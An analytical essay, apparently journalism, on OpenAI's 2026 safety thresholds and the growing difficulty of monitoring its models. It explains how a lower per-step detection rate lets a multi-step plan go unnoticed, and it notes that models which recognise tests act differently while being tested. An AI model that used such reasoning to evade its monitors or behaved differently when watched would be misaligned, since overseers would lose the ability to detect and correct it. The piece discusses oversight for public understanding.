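A moderate decline in a monitor's detection rate can make a model much more likely to escape notice. Suppose a model needs five steps to carry out a plan. If the monitor has a 90 percent chance of catching it at each step, the chance of missing all five is 1 in 100,000. If the monitor has only a 50 percent chance at each step, the chance of missing all five is 1 in 32. These figures assume that missing one step doesn't make the monitor more likely to miss the others. A model that has learned one reliable way to hide would escape notice much more often.

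As models become harder to monitor, their safety records also become harder to interpret. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) observes that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If a model and its successor each misbehave 100 times, but monitors catch 80 cases from the first and only 40 from the second, the successor will look twice as safe to OpenAI.

OpenAI can partly correct for this by instructing a model to misbehave and counting how often the monitors detect it. Such a test could set a number for the first threshold, such as catching 95 percent of planted sabotage. But a model that recognises the test may write its reasoning more openly than usual, and GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests more often than its predecessor.

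### Is OpenAI applying the 2023 clause or revising its argument?

OpenAI could fairly say that it did in 2026 what it had promised in 2023. The clause listed help to malicious actors as a reason for OpenAI to change its plans, and OpenAI restricted Astra for that reason. In the same essay, OpenAI expected that developers would need to slow down "at critical junctures" and asked for standards on when to stop a training run. Altman still defends iterative deployment, and the November limits resemble it in that developers would raise them as they learned more. OpenAI also thinks it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". On this reading, the company adjusted because the balance had shifted for certain uses and models.

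The other reading is that OpenAI has begun to give up the premise that developers learn how to make AI safe by running it. They can learn from a system only if they can see what it does and why. If each new model is harder to monitor than the last, OpenAI learns less about alignment from each release while the stakes rise. In March 2025, OpenAI treated safety as a science that advances through deployment, and release was the default. In November 2026, it wanted developers to demonstrate their safeguards before going past a threshold.

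Altman and Brockman also wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The original argument was that a developer who learned enough from each system could eventually build superintelligence safely. If perfect alignment isn't enough, no amount of learning about alignment will make it safe to build AI without limit, and developers need a point at which to stop. Mowshowitz thinks this should worry OpenAI more than it does. He argues in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", because strong forces will push people to hand control to a superintelligence once it exists.

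The first reading fits what OpenAI did in 2026, when its pauses lasted days or weeks and a stronger model followed each one. The second fits what it proposed in November. But the rule OpenAI now recommends would have called into question its release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came five days before Pachocki's essay, even though the model was harder to monitor in some tests. OpenAI could answer that GPT-6.2 is below the first threshold, but nobody can check that because the threshold has no number.

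OpenAI will face a harder decision as it approaches a log-perplexity of 0.7. Its graph already includes an unreleased model beyond GPT-6.2. Pachocki expects abilities that nobody may be testing for to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though Exame stresses that this range is a forecast, not the limit he wants. If monitoring hasn't improved and rivals haven't agreed to any limit by the time OpenAI reaches that range, it will have to stop alone or go ahead without the safeguards it has asked everyone to demonstrate.
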